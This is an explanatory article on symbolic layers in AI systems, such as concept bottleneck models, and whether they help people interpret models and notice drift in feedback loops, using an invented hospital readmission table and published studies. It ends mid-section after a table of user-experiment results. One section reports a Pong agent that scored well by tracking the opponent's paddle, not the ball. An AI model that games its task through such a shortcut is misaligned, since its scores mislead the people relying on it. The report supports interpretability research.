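# Do symbolic layers make AI systems easier to interpret and to monitor for drift in feedback loops?

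## Symbolic layers, drift and feedback loops

A symbolic layer is a stage inside an AI system that holds named variables people can read and the rules or formula that turn them into a decision. A neural network fills in the variables from raw data such as images or text. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one for knee X-rays. Their first network estimates ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and a small second network predicts the severity of the arthritis from those ten numbers alone. Most deep learning systems have no such stage. They turn pixels or words into an answer using millions of numerical parameters, and nobody can say what any single one stands for.

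The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s reasoned from explicit rules that people could read. MYCIN, a medical program, could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Such programs struggled with messy input. Neural networks handle it well but don't provide a list of rules for their decisions. Neurosymbolic AI tries to combine the two approaches, often by using a network for perception and symbols for reasoning. *Symbols and Neurons*, a 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, covers 273 studies that use symbols to explain or constrain deep networks. It classes 123 of them as hybrids, in which symbols take part in the decision itself, and reports a marked turn toward such designs after 2020.

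Advocates promise that symbolic layers will let people understand what an AI system is doing and notice when it starts to go wrong. Noticing is harder in clinical risk scoring, policing and recommendation, because the system's decisions change the data it later learns from.

### A hospital example

In this invented example, with invented numbers, a hospital wants to predict which patients will be readmitted within thirty days of discharge. A neural network processes each discharge note and sets two variables, "heart failure" and "lives alone", to yes or no. A four-line table then gives the risk of readmission for each combination, and a nurse phones every patient whose risk is 30 percent or more.

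| Heart failure | Lives alone | Risk of readmission | Follow-up call |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10% | no |
| no | yes | 15% | no |
| yes | no | 25% | no |
| yes | yes | 35% | yes |

"Lives alone" is a symbol, an intermediate variable that people named. The two symbols and the four-line table make up the symbolic layer. The network underneath, which sets the symbols, is as opaque as any other.

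Koh and colleagues call this kind of system a concept bottleneck model. A function *g* maps the input *x* (here the note) to the symbols, and a function *f* maps the symbols to the prediction, so the output is *f*(*g*(*x*)). The note can affect the predicted risk only through the symbols. This bottleneck makes corrections possible. Suppose a nurse knows that the daughter of a patient with heart failure has moved in. The nurse changes "lives alone" from yes to no, the system recomputes, and the patient's predicted risk drops from 35 to 25 percent, which takes the patient off the call list. Researchers call this edit an intervention. Koh and colleagues stress that it changes a value inside the model and nothing in the patient's life. Medical papers also use "intervention" for treatments, so it is safer not to use the word for the phone call.

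All of this depends on grounding, the learned link between a symbol and what its name refers to. If the network has learned to set "lives alone" whenever a note mentions a walking frame, the table still works as written, but the label is wrong. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut when the wrong link still produces correct final answers in training. Leakage is a different fault, in which a symbol's value carries information beyond what its name means. For example, a network that outputs 0.7 for "lives alone", instead of yes or no, can use the decimals to encode some information about how frail the patient is.

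Real systems of this kind exist. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, have a large language model answer yes/no questions about each case, such as "Does the doctor note describe an elderly patient?" A logistic regression then computes the probability of the outcome:

*p* = σ(θ₀ + θ₁φ₁ + … + θ_Kφ_K)

Each φ is the answer to one question (1 for yes, 0 for no), each θ is the weight of that answer, and σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. The number of questions, *K*, is often around five, but the set of possible questions is open-ended. Feng and colleagues use the example of readmission, where even "smoking status" has endless variants, from whether the patient has quit to substance use in general. In their system, the language model proposes the questions and a statistical test on the data accepts or rejects them.

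### Two kinds of drift and two meanings of "concept"

A model learns from the past, and the world moves on. Statisticians write *X* for the inputs and *Y* for the outcome, and split their joint distribution at time *t* into two factors:

P_t(X, Y) = P_t(X) × P_t(Y | X)

The first factor describes how often each input occurs, and the second gives the probability of each outcome for a given input. Either can change without the other.

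Covariate drift is a change over time in P(X). For example, the population around the invented hospital might age, so that more of its patients live alone. The four risks in the table would still be correct, but more patients would fall in the "lives alone" rows. Concept drift is a change over time in P(Y|X). For example, a new drug might keep heart-failure patients out of hospital. If the notes don't mention the drug, the notes and symbols would look the same as last year, but the risks of 25 and 35 in the table would be too high.

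The source of some changes is hard to identify from the symbols alone. If the hospital adopts a new template for its notes, the inputs change, and the network may start to miss "lives alone". Anyone who monitors only the symbols would then see fewer patients who live alone, even though the actual number has not changed.

The terminology is confusing, especially the word "concept". In explainable AI, it means roughly what "symbol" means above. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) uses it as shorthand for "higher-level symbolic representations", and *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) cites a definition in terms of human-interpretable features of the input, while noting that definitions vary across the literature. In research on drift, a concept is a relation or a distribution. In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) trace the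 shift from an early definition, a set of objects or a function from *X* to *Y*, to the one they adopt, the joint distribution P(X, Y). A concept bottleneck model can therefore undergo concept drift even if none of its own concepts change, as in the example of the new heart drug.

Even within the drift literature, the meaning of "concept drift" varies. Webb and colleagues define it as any change in P(X, Y), which includes covariate drift, and the review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) does the same. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) reserves "real concept drift" for changes in P(Y|X) and calls changes in P(X) "virtual". The narrow sense, P(Y|X) only, is the useful one for hospitals, and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) likewise treats covariate shift and concept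 drift as separate things to test for. From here on, "concept drift" has that narrow sense, and "symbol" replaces "concept" in its other sense.

### The phone call comes back as data

So far the drift has come from outside, through an ageing town or a new drug. The nurse's calls can also cause drift. Suppose they work, and the readmission rate among patients with heart failure who live alone falls from 35 to 20 percent. A year later the hospital refits its table on fresh records. The bottom row now shows 20 percent, which is below the threshold, so the calls to these patients stop even though they still need them.

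In a feedback loop, a system's outputs alter the data that people later use to test or retrain it. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example involving a drug. A risk score shows that the drug raises the chance of an emergency admission, doctors take patients off it, and admissions fall. If analysts then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and later outcomes, it will underestimate the drug's danger. The effect of repeated refitting depends on how strongly people act on the score.

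Fybish and Susnjak (2025) also use hospital readmission as a running example in their review of this literature, *When Predictions Shape Reality*. They classify a successful follow-up as a change in the relationship between features and outcome, which is concept drift in the narrow sense. Drift that the deployed system itself causes is called performative drift, and it can also take the covariate form, for instance when a triage tool changes which patients arrive. The readmission loop is self-negating because the forecast triggers the action that prevents the outcome. Fybish and Susnjak contrast it with a mortality forecast that leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies as predicted.

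Past decisions can shape the records before anyone deploys a model. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) retells the case of a model that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model for triage would have taken away the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk.

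### Understanding a system and noticing its decline

The case for symbolic layers includes two claims that need separate evidence. One is that the layers help people understand the system better, and the other is that they help people detect its degradation sooner, or diagnose it better once they know about it.

A symbolic layer could make a system easier to interpret without making drift easier to monitor, or the reverse. A doctor can memorize the four-line table and not know that the heart drug has made half of it obsolete, because the table looks the same as before. A statistician could set an alarm on the daily share of patients marked "lives alone", and it would work even if nobody on the wards had ever seen the table.

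Earlier detection and better diagnosis are also separate benefits. The hypothetical hospital has to wait thirty days to learn whether a patient was readmitted, so a monitor that counts readmissions is always at least a month behind. A monitor on the symbols could react within a day to a change in the patients or in the notes. This head start is usually measured as lead time, the time between a monitor's alarm and a later measurable loss of performance. After the alarm, somebody must find out whether the patients changed, the network began to misread the notes, the risks in the table went out of date, or the calls prevented readmissions. Named variables might help with this diagnosis even when they don't provide an earlier warning.

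"Interpretable" also needs a careful definition. Lipton complained a decade ago that researchers claim interpretability without defining it, and found that the word covers several distinct ideas. Three abilities matter to a person who has to work with a system.

The person may be able to follow the steps. Lipton's strictest version of this requires that someone can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. A table with four lines passes easily, but one with thousands would fail even if its words were readable. In the hospital, a person can follow the steps only from the symbols onward, because how the network got from the note to "lives alone" stays hidden.

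A second ability is predicting the system's answer before seeing it. A nurse who has the symbols can look up the answer in the table. With only the note, the nurse must also guess which symbols the network will assign to it, which is harder and closer to the nurse's actual work.

Safety arguments depend most on people's ability to find errors. The nurse would have to notice that the system has marked a patient with a live-in daughter as living alone, or that the 35 percent figure is no longer correct for any patient.

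Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone got the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model differed. People who saw a short formula with its coefficients were better at predicting the model's output. Yet in most of the experiments, people who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes. The paper concludes that designers should test on users whether an interpretable model has its intended effects. Participants were given the facts about each apartment, so the results are relevant to the formula part of a symbolic layer but don't test how its symbols are grounded.

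### Who makes the claim and who doubts it

Neurosymbolic researchers are the main advocates of the view that symbolic layers make AI systems easier to interpret. Stan and colleagues hold that rules, decision trees and structured knowledge are closer to human reasoning than highlighted pixels are. But they warn that "symbolic form alone does not guarantee interpretability", and they found few studies that had tested explanations on people.

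In *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that when a network passes symbols to a rule-based reasoner, an auditor can trace any error to either perception or a rule. They also include monitoring for distribution shift as a stage of an audit. Their term "symbolic concept drift" uses "drift" in another sense, to describe a body of written knowledge that has gone out of date. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) addresses only monitoring. It compares rule sets from successive periods and treats the differences as signs of drift, though no single measure behaved the same way across all malware families.

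Lipton, however, denies that rule systems and decision trees are inherently interpretable, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues distrust intuition about interpretability. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that, without outcome data, no monitor can detect a change in P(Y|X) that leaves P(X) unchanged. Liley and colleagues do not discuss symbolic layers, but their analysis of retraining covers risk scores in general, including those with readable variables.

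## How a symbolic layer turns an input into a decision

The nurse's table takes a yes or a no for each symbol, but neural networks usually output probabilities. A discharge note might mention a daughter without making clear whether she lives with the patient. A symbolic layer can carry that uncertainty through to the decision.

Write *x* for the note, *c* for one combination of symbol values and *y* for readmission. The network supplies *p*(*c* | *x*), the probability of each combination given the note. The table supplies *p*(*y* | *c*), the risk of readmission for each combination. The layer multiplies the two and adds up the results over all combinations:

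*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ_c *p*(*y* | *c*) × *p*(*c* | *x*)

Suppose a ward with sicker patients uses a new table, with higher risks and a threshold of 0.35 for the follow-up call. For one patient, the network outputs 0.9 for "heart failure" and 0.6 for "lives alone". If the two symbols are independent given the note, the probability of each combination is the product of the individual probabilities.

| Heart failure | Lives alone | Probability of this combination | Risk | Contribution |
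|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.270 |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.3 | 0.108 |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.012 |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.004 |

The contributions add up to 0.394, so the patient gets a call. If the nurse corrects "lives alone" to false, two of the four rows drop out and the risk becomes 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.28. That is below the threshold, so the patient comes off the list. If the nurse instead confirms that the patient lives alone, the risk rises to 0.47. Whether the patient lives alone therefore changes the risk by 19 percentage points and determines whether the patient gets a call. The nurse can work this out before checking, and so can tell when a quick check is worth the trouble.

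A simpler system would round 0.9 and 0.6 up to yes and return a risk of 0.5. That is easier to follow, but it hides the network's uncertainty about the patient's home. Unrounded values can be useful warnings. When Feng and colleagues gave their bird classifier a picture of a dog wearing rainbow wings, the language model returned 0.5 for whether the image showed vibrant feathers, with the explanation that the colors were vibrant but the wings had no feathers.

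The formula rests on two assumptions. Strictly, the first factor should be *p*(*y* | *c*, *x*), the risk given both the symbols and the note. The layer drops the *x*, so the note can affect the risk only through the symbols, which is the bottleneck. This makes the layer readable, but it reduces accuracy whenever the symbols leave out something important, such as a missed prescription.

The other assumption, independence, has little effect here. However strongly heart failure and living alone went together, the total would stay between 0.39 and 0.40. Independence causes more trouble when symbols exclude each other. Suppose a note makes clear that a patient has either a live-in carer or a place in a nursing home, but not which. If the network gives each symbol 0.5, independence puts a probability of one quarter on both being true and another quarter on neither. The network can only satisfy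 the rule "exactly one" by outputting 1 for one symbol and 0 for the other. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proved that training under logical constraints biases such networks toward this overconfidence. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) showed that they can never represent uncertainty over some combinations of symbols. In this example, a nurse would see a 1 where the right value was 0.5. Designers can avoid the problem by modelling the symbols jointly, but this takes more computation.

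The sum also becomes impractical to compute as the number of symbols grows. Two yes/no symbols give four rows and ten give 1,024. The 112 bird attributes that Koh and colleagues used would give more than 10³³. Their models skip the sum and feed the estimated symbol values directly into the function *f*.

### Does the decision pass through the symbols?

Designers can build a symbolic layer in at least four ways, which differ in how much of the decision a person can follow.

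| Design | What a person can read | Does the decision pass through it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | Symbols, sometimes the formula | Yes, unless designers add a way around |
| Neural perception with fixed rules | Symbols and rules | Yes |
| Rules learned with the network | Symbols and rules | Partly, because a network chooses or writes the rule |
| Rules extracted afterwards | Rules | No |

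### Concept bottleneck models

In the original concept bottleneck models, people choose the symbols and label them in the training data. Koh and colleagues tried three ways of training the two parts. In the independent version, *f* learns from the true symbol values and gets *g*'s predictions, with their mistakes, only at deployment. In the sequential version, *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from its predictions, including the mistakes. The joint version trains both at once, minimizing the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the symbols. When λ is small, training can move the predicted symbols away from their labels if that improves the answer.

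The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knee X-rays. In grading severity from 0 to 3, the sequential and joint versions had a root-mean-square error of 0.42, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. Accuracy did fall on photographs of 200 bird species, where the joint version misclassified 20 percent and the other two versions 24 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for the ordinary network.

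Koh and colleagues then replaced predicted symbols with true ones. Correcting two of the ten X-ray symbols cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent version did best, as expected, since its *f* had learned from true values. But a joint model with λ set to 0.01 got slightly worse when corrected. Its symbols no longer matched their names well, so the true values were the wrong input for its *f*. All the corrections came from labels already in the dataset, so the experiment measures what accurate corrections can achieve but not how often a busy radiologist would make them.

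The decision passes through the symbols, but a person may still be unable to follow the last step. In the X-ray model, that step, *f*, was a three-layer neural network. When Koh and colleagues replaced it with a linear formula, which is much easier to read, corrections helped less, for reasons they could not explain.

Designers sometimes add a direct connection from *x* to *y* to make up for missing symbols. Correcting a symbol may then only partly correct *y*, because the direct connection may carry the same information. The readmission model by Feng and colleagues has a similar connection. It combines four symbols from clinical notes with the risk score from an existing model based on lab results and other tabular records. If a clinician corrected a symbol such as "history of drug use", the prediction would change, but part of it would still come from the existing model's score. The team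 trained the combined model on 1,000 heart-failure patients and tested it on 500. AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.60 to 0.64. The gain is small, and the 95 percent interval for the new figure is 0.58 to 0.70. Four clinicians rated the symbols 2.5 out of 3 for relevance, and the features from other methods at most 2.1. They found the existing model's top features hard to interpret.

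### Fixed rules on top of a network

In other systems, people write the rules in advance and the network only supplies the facts. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language for this. In its main demonstration, a program takes two images of handwritten digits and returns their sum. The network estimates which digit each image shows, and a hand-written rule does the addition. To find the probability that the sum is 8, the program adds up the probabilities of all the pairs of digits that sum to 8. This is the formula above with a table of 100 rows, in which every "risk" is 0 or 1. Because the addition rule is part of the program, a system trained on single digits could also add three-digit numbers, with somewhat lower accuracy.

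Such a program can also calculate how much each symbol matters in a given case. In another example, a player wins if a ball is red or at least one of two coins shows heads. The network gives heads a probability of 0.9 for the first coin and 0.2 for the second, and the chance of winning is 0.96. The derivative of that chance with respect to the probability of heads is 0.4 for the first coin and 0.05 for the second, so a small error in the first probability changes the result eight times as much as the same error in the second. The 19 points for "lives alone" are the same kind of quantity.

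Every answer passes through the digits and the rule, but the digits can still be wrong. DeepProbLog learned from the sums alone, without labels for individual digits. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) found that most frameworks work this way, although one of the three it compared, DomiKnowS, lets designers train each symbol on its own labels. Without such labels, reasoning shortcuts are possible.

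Some designers use rules only as a penalty during training, so the finished network computes its answers without them. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that penalties encourage compliance but can't guarantee it on future inputs. An explicit layer can instead check every output while the system runs.

### Rules learned together with the network

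Hand-written rules require knowledge that people may not have. Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, train a rulebook along with the network. Each rule gives every symbol one of three roles: it must be true, it must be false, or it is irrelevant. "Call if heart failure is true and lives alone is true" would be one such rule. For each input, a neural selector picks a rule *r* from the book, and the system applies it to the predicted symbols. The prediction adds up over all rules and all combinations of symbols:

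*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ_r Σ_c *p*(*y* | *c*, *r*) × *p*(*c* | *x*) × *p*(*r* | *x*)

The last factor depends on *x* because the selector uses the raw input, so the note can influence the decision without going through the symbols. Debot and colleagues prove that, with the right rules, the selector can produce any answer for any patient, whatever the symbols are. Suppose the book has three rules: "always yes", "yes if every symbol is true" and "yes if every symbol is false". To output yes, the selector picks the first rule. To output no, it picks the second rule if any symbol is false, and the third if all of them are true.

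Debot and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the model can in theory match an ordinary network's accuracy even with a poor set of symbols. It is a problem for the nurse, because the screen could show a valid rule and correct symbols next to a decision that the selector had in effect already made. Debot and colleagues accept that the selector is only as interpretable as the rules it chooses from, and train the model to prefer rules that resemble typical patterns of symbols.

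People can still inspect the rule book before anyone uses the system. Verification software can test whether a property holds no matter which rule the selector picks. The hospital could test that the system never calls a patient who has neither symbol, and a book containing the rule "always yes" would fail. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) describes such a check for birds, in which "black wings" must rule out both "white wings" and "pigeon". Experts can also add their own rules or forbid a symbol from playing a certain role.

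In the system from *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023), networks also generate the rule for each case by determining each symbol's role and relevance. A person can read the rule for one patient, but there is no short, fixed set of rules to check in advance.

### Rules extracted afterwards

The fourth approach leaves an ordinary network unchanged. After training, analysts fit a decision tree or a set of if–then rules to its inputs and outputs. The tree or rules only describe the decisions, which the network still makes. Stan and colleagues put 79 of their 273 studies in this group.

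The value of the description depends on its fidelity, usually measured as the share of cases where the rules and the network give the same answer. If they agree on 950 of 1,000 patients, fidelity is 95 percent. Accuracy is the share of answers that match what happened to the patients, so a rule can predict a patient's outcome correctly even when the network gives a different answer.

A high average agreement between the rules and the network can hide failures concentrated in one group. If all 50 disagreements involve patients over 85, the rules will badly mislead anyone who relies on them for that group. The rules and the network can also reach the same answers for different reasons. Suppose nearly all heart-failure patients in the sample take the same drug, and the network responds to the drug's name in the note. A rule about heart failure would match the network's decisions almost perfectly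 until doctors switched to a different drug. Stan and colleagues list "surrogate drift" among the typical pitfalls of extracted rules.

They also warn that extracted rules can mislead if they don't reproduce the network's decisions. A complete set of rules for a large network may be unattainable, but each rule should at least be true of the network. Guo and colleagues are stricter, and regard an approximate explanation that obscures the real decision boundary as legally insufficient in high-stakes settings.

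Analysts can also look for symbols inside a network that is already trained. Koh and colleagues did this with linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a symbol from the network's internal activity. On the X-rays, the probes' estimates of the symbols had an average error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. If a doctor overwrites a probe's output, the network's answer stays the same, because the probe only reads the network's activity.

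### The case for the layer

In a recent statement of the proponents' case, Marra and colleagues hold that neurosymbolic models are typically interpretable by design if the symbolic reasoning is small enough to follow and the symbols mean the same thing in the network as they do to its users. A person can then trace which symbols led to a prediction and how. This trace is faithful to the symbolic step but doesn't explain how the network produced the symbols.

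Proponents also value constraints that software can check. A "shield" is a symbolic component that blocks or repairs a proposed action if it breaks a formal rule. Its guarantee depends on the network reading the input correctly. For example, a proof that the hospital calls every heart-failure patient who lives alone covers only the patients whom the network has marked that way. Nobody can prove that a network will recognize a red wing in every light, so Guo and colleagues rate concept bottleneck models low on verification, although they rate them high on traceability and correction.

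Correction has the best experimental support, from the X-ray results. It is also fast: a nurse's edit takes effect at once, and Guo and colleagues note that adding a rule to a system like DeepProbLog changes its behavior without fully retraining the network. Koh and colleagues also found that bottleneck models made fewer errors than an ordinary network when conditions changed. They pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 63 percent wrong and the bottleneck models 48 to 50 percent. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary set of symbols to give the same protection.

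*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* argues that most explanation methods give users no way to act on what they find, short of retraining and hoping for a better model. It proposes a repeated cycle in which a person queries the network in formal logic, accepts or rejects a revision, and trains the resulting constraint back into the network. For example, the person can query whether people with the same risk get the same outcome regardless of group. The paper argues that the extracted knowledge also allows "comparative evaluations". But the method belongs with the training penalties, so the network still computes its answers without using the rules.

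Comparing versions is important for detecting drift. If the hospital refits its table and a risk falls from 35 to 20 percent, anyone can see the change and ask about it. Two versions of an ordinary network differ in millions of parameters that a reader can't interpret. But the comparison only works if the symbols have kept their meaning. If the hospital retrains the network as well, the network may start to assign "lives alone" based on different phrases in the notes while the table stays the same. Joint training makes this more likely because it adjusts the symbols to improve the answer.

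### Symbols as an interface

Some proponents no longer require the system to reason with the symbols. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) leaves open whether AI needs symbols for its own reasoning, but argues that people need them to communicate with it. In the paper's design, the system decides using only its internal models and builds a symbolic account in parallel.

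One of Kambhampati and colleagues' programs explains why it chose a different plan from the one the user expected. The user supplies a vocabulary, with examples for each term. The program samples from its opaque model and fits a partial symbolic model to the samples, which might show that the expected plan lacked a necessary condition. It attaches an uncertainty to the explanation, and if it finds none, it can flag the vocabulary as incomplete. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are approximate and that the link between symbols and data is "noisy at best".

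Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that explicit reasoning with symbols makes up for information that a simplified model leaves out, so richer models need less of it. A traffic light reduces a complicated intersection to three colors because human drivers can't take in everything. Self-driving cars with a detailed model of the intersection might not need the light, but pedestrians and regulators still would. Sun concludes that symbols move from inside the machine to its interface with people, where they "need not mirror the internal computation". Sun presents no experiments to support this argument.

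A symbolic layer that describes a system's decisions without determining them gives up much of the original promise. It is only as good as its match with how the system actually decides, and somebody has to measure that match. This fidelity problem also affects chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. In the hospital example, a nurse could correct "lives alone" in such a layer without changing the risk score. A drift monitor on the symbols could also miss a change in the system, because the symbols might stay the same.

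Sun's argument is stronger when symbols are used as requirements. The hospital can adopt the rule "call every heart-failure patient who lives alone", find those patients in its own records, and check whether each one got a call. This check works on any system, including one with no symbols inside it.

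## What people find when they read the layer

People who read symbolic layers have found serious faults that did not show up in the models' test scores. In two detailed cases, one from a video game and one from medicine, the readers were researchers who had built the models or worked closely with them. Controlled experiments, most of them with members of the public, have had less encouraging results.

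### Pong agents that ignored the ball

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play nine Atari games through a symbolic layer. The layer lists the objects on the screen with their positions and other properties, then computes relations between them. In Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, one such relation is the vertical distance between a paddle and the ball. A small neural network learned by trial and error to choose moves from these symbols. The researchers then converted the network into a decision tree, which played the game.

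The Pong agent scored 17.2 on average, on a scale from −21 to 21, compared with 14.6 for a human player and 16.4 for an ordinary deep network working from the pixels. No problem was visible in these scores. But when the researchers followed the tree's path for a single moment of play, they saw that the agent was largely ignoring the ball and choosing its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles.

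The game's built-in opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay, so the position of its paddle was nearly as useful as the position of the ball. The correlation between the two heights was 99.6 percent over 100,000 frames of random play. Delfosse and colleagues think the paddle may have been the more reliable signal, because the ball flickers on the screen.

To test this reading of the tree, they ran the agents in a version of Pong where the opponent still plays but is invisible. The scores of the tree agent and the deep networks fell to the level of random play. Hiding the paddle is a form of covariate drift. No one could have detected this weakness from scores in the ordinary game, because the correlation always held there.

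Importance maps, the usual tool for inspecting deep networks, had been misleading. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, and they had marked the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. They don't show how the network uses that information, whereas the tree showed the exact quantity and the threshold.

To fix this, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained the agent without it. The new agent scored 17.5 in the ordinary game and could also play against the invisible opponent.

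This case tests whether people can read the rules much more than whether the symbols are well grounded, because the software took the objects' positions from the game's memory, which made the symbols almost perfect. Delfosse and colleagues also simulated a worse detector that missed 5 percent of objects and blurred their positions, and agents learned about as well in every game but one. However, those agents chose their moves with a neural network that nobody could read. The tree also depended on a good vocabulary, and its scores were lower in six of the nine games without ready-made relations such as distance.

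### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Cooper (1997) lists eight methods, including neural networks, logistic regression and a program that learns rules. The neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

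The asthma case that Lipton retells comes from this project. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the rule learner produced the asthma rule. At the next project meeting, doctors told the team that the pattern was probably real because asthmatics watch their breathing, seek help early and get more aggressive treatment, often in intensive care.

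The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern from the same data. The team could have fixed that one error, for instance by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they worried that they had no way to look for others. If hospitals also treated pregnant women aggressively, the network might have predicted lower risk for them and recommended sending them home. The team decided to go ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could fix it by changing one weight.

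Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. They used a model that adds up separate terms:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ_j f_j(x_j) + Σ_{i,j} f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Each *f_j* is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each *f_ij* is a heat map for a pair of features, so a reader can look at every term on its own. The features come straight from the patient's record, so the model has the readable part of a symbolic layer but no neural network for perception. The model had 56 terms and an AUC of 0.857, higher than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846).

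The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. Suppose a patient's other terms add up to −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 percent risk of death. An asthma term of −0.5 (an invented value) would lower the risk to 6 percent. If a doctor changed the term to +0.5, the risk would be 15 percent.

In the other terms, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, probably for the same reason as asthma. Nobody on the project had known about the chest pain effect, because the rule learner of the 1990s had produced no rule about it. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led the researchers to discover that the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Apparently someone had coded every rate in that range as zero, meaning normal.

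The asthma fault came from past treatment decisions. A feedback loop produces the same kind of error, as when the invented hospital refits its table after a year of phone calls. Test data from the same hospitals can't reveal the fault because they contain the same treatment effects. If no one had read the model, the first evidence of the fault would have been the deaths of asthmatics sent home because of its predictions.

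*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld, 2018) lists drift, including drift caused by the deployment itself, among the reasons for building readable models, because such models help users see when a model is failing to generalize. The refitted hospital table shows both this benefit and its limit. Its bottom row now gives a 20 percent risk for heart-failure patients who live alone, while the row above still gives 25 percent for those who don't. An attentive nurse would wonder why living alone seems to lower the risk. But if the calls had cut the risk only from 35 to 28 percent, the patients would still have dropped below the 30 percent threshold, while the rows would have stayed in the expected order and the table would have looked reasonable.

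The asthma rule contradicted common sense, which helped its readers, but they still needed doctors to explain it. Whether it was an error depended on how the model was used. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting costs would want the model to include the pattern, since asthmatics who get prompt care do die less often. The same term is dangerous in a model used to decide whom to admit. The data cannot supply the right value because they contain too few asthmatics who went without the extra care. Weld suggests adding the missing information as a new feature, such as whether a lung specialist has recently seen the patient, and retraining the model.

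### Experiments with readable formulas

In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the model was a linear formula that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw its coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The two-feature version added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot.

The first ten test apartments were ordinary, but the last was a 726-square-foot one-bedroom with three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But on the ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although following it more closely would have made them more accurate. On the last apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price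 than people who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

In the third experiment, the 1,000 participants instead priced all the apartments themselves before they learned that there was a model. This time, seeing the formula did no harm. In the fourth, with 800 participants, seeing the formula did harm again, but the harm essentially disappeared for those who were also warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

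Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. The coefficients may have distracted people from the apartment itself. In the first two experiments, people also had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price, and those who knew the formula guessed well, which may have anchored them on a number that was too high. The interface can easily address both problems, without a readable model, by asking for the user's own judgment first and by flagging unusual cases.

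### Experiments with symbols

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested concept bottleneck models, in which the symbols can be wrong. They analyzed data from 705 people: 363 classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 classified sparrows as one of two species. Each person judged ten items. The models used six symbols, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. For people who had a model's help, the model answered eight of the ten items correctly.

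| What participants saw | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and the symbols | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and symbols they could change | 83% | 83% |

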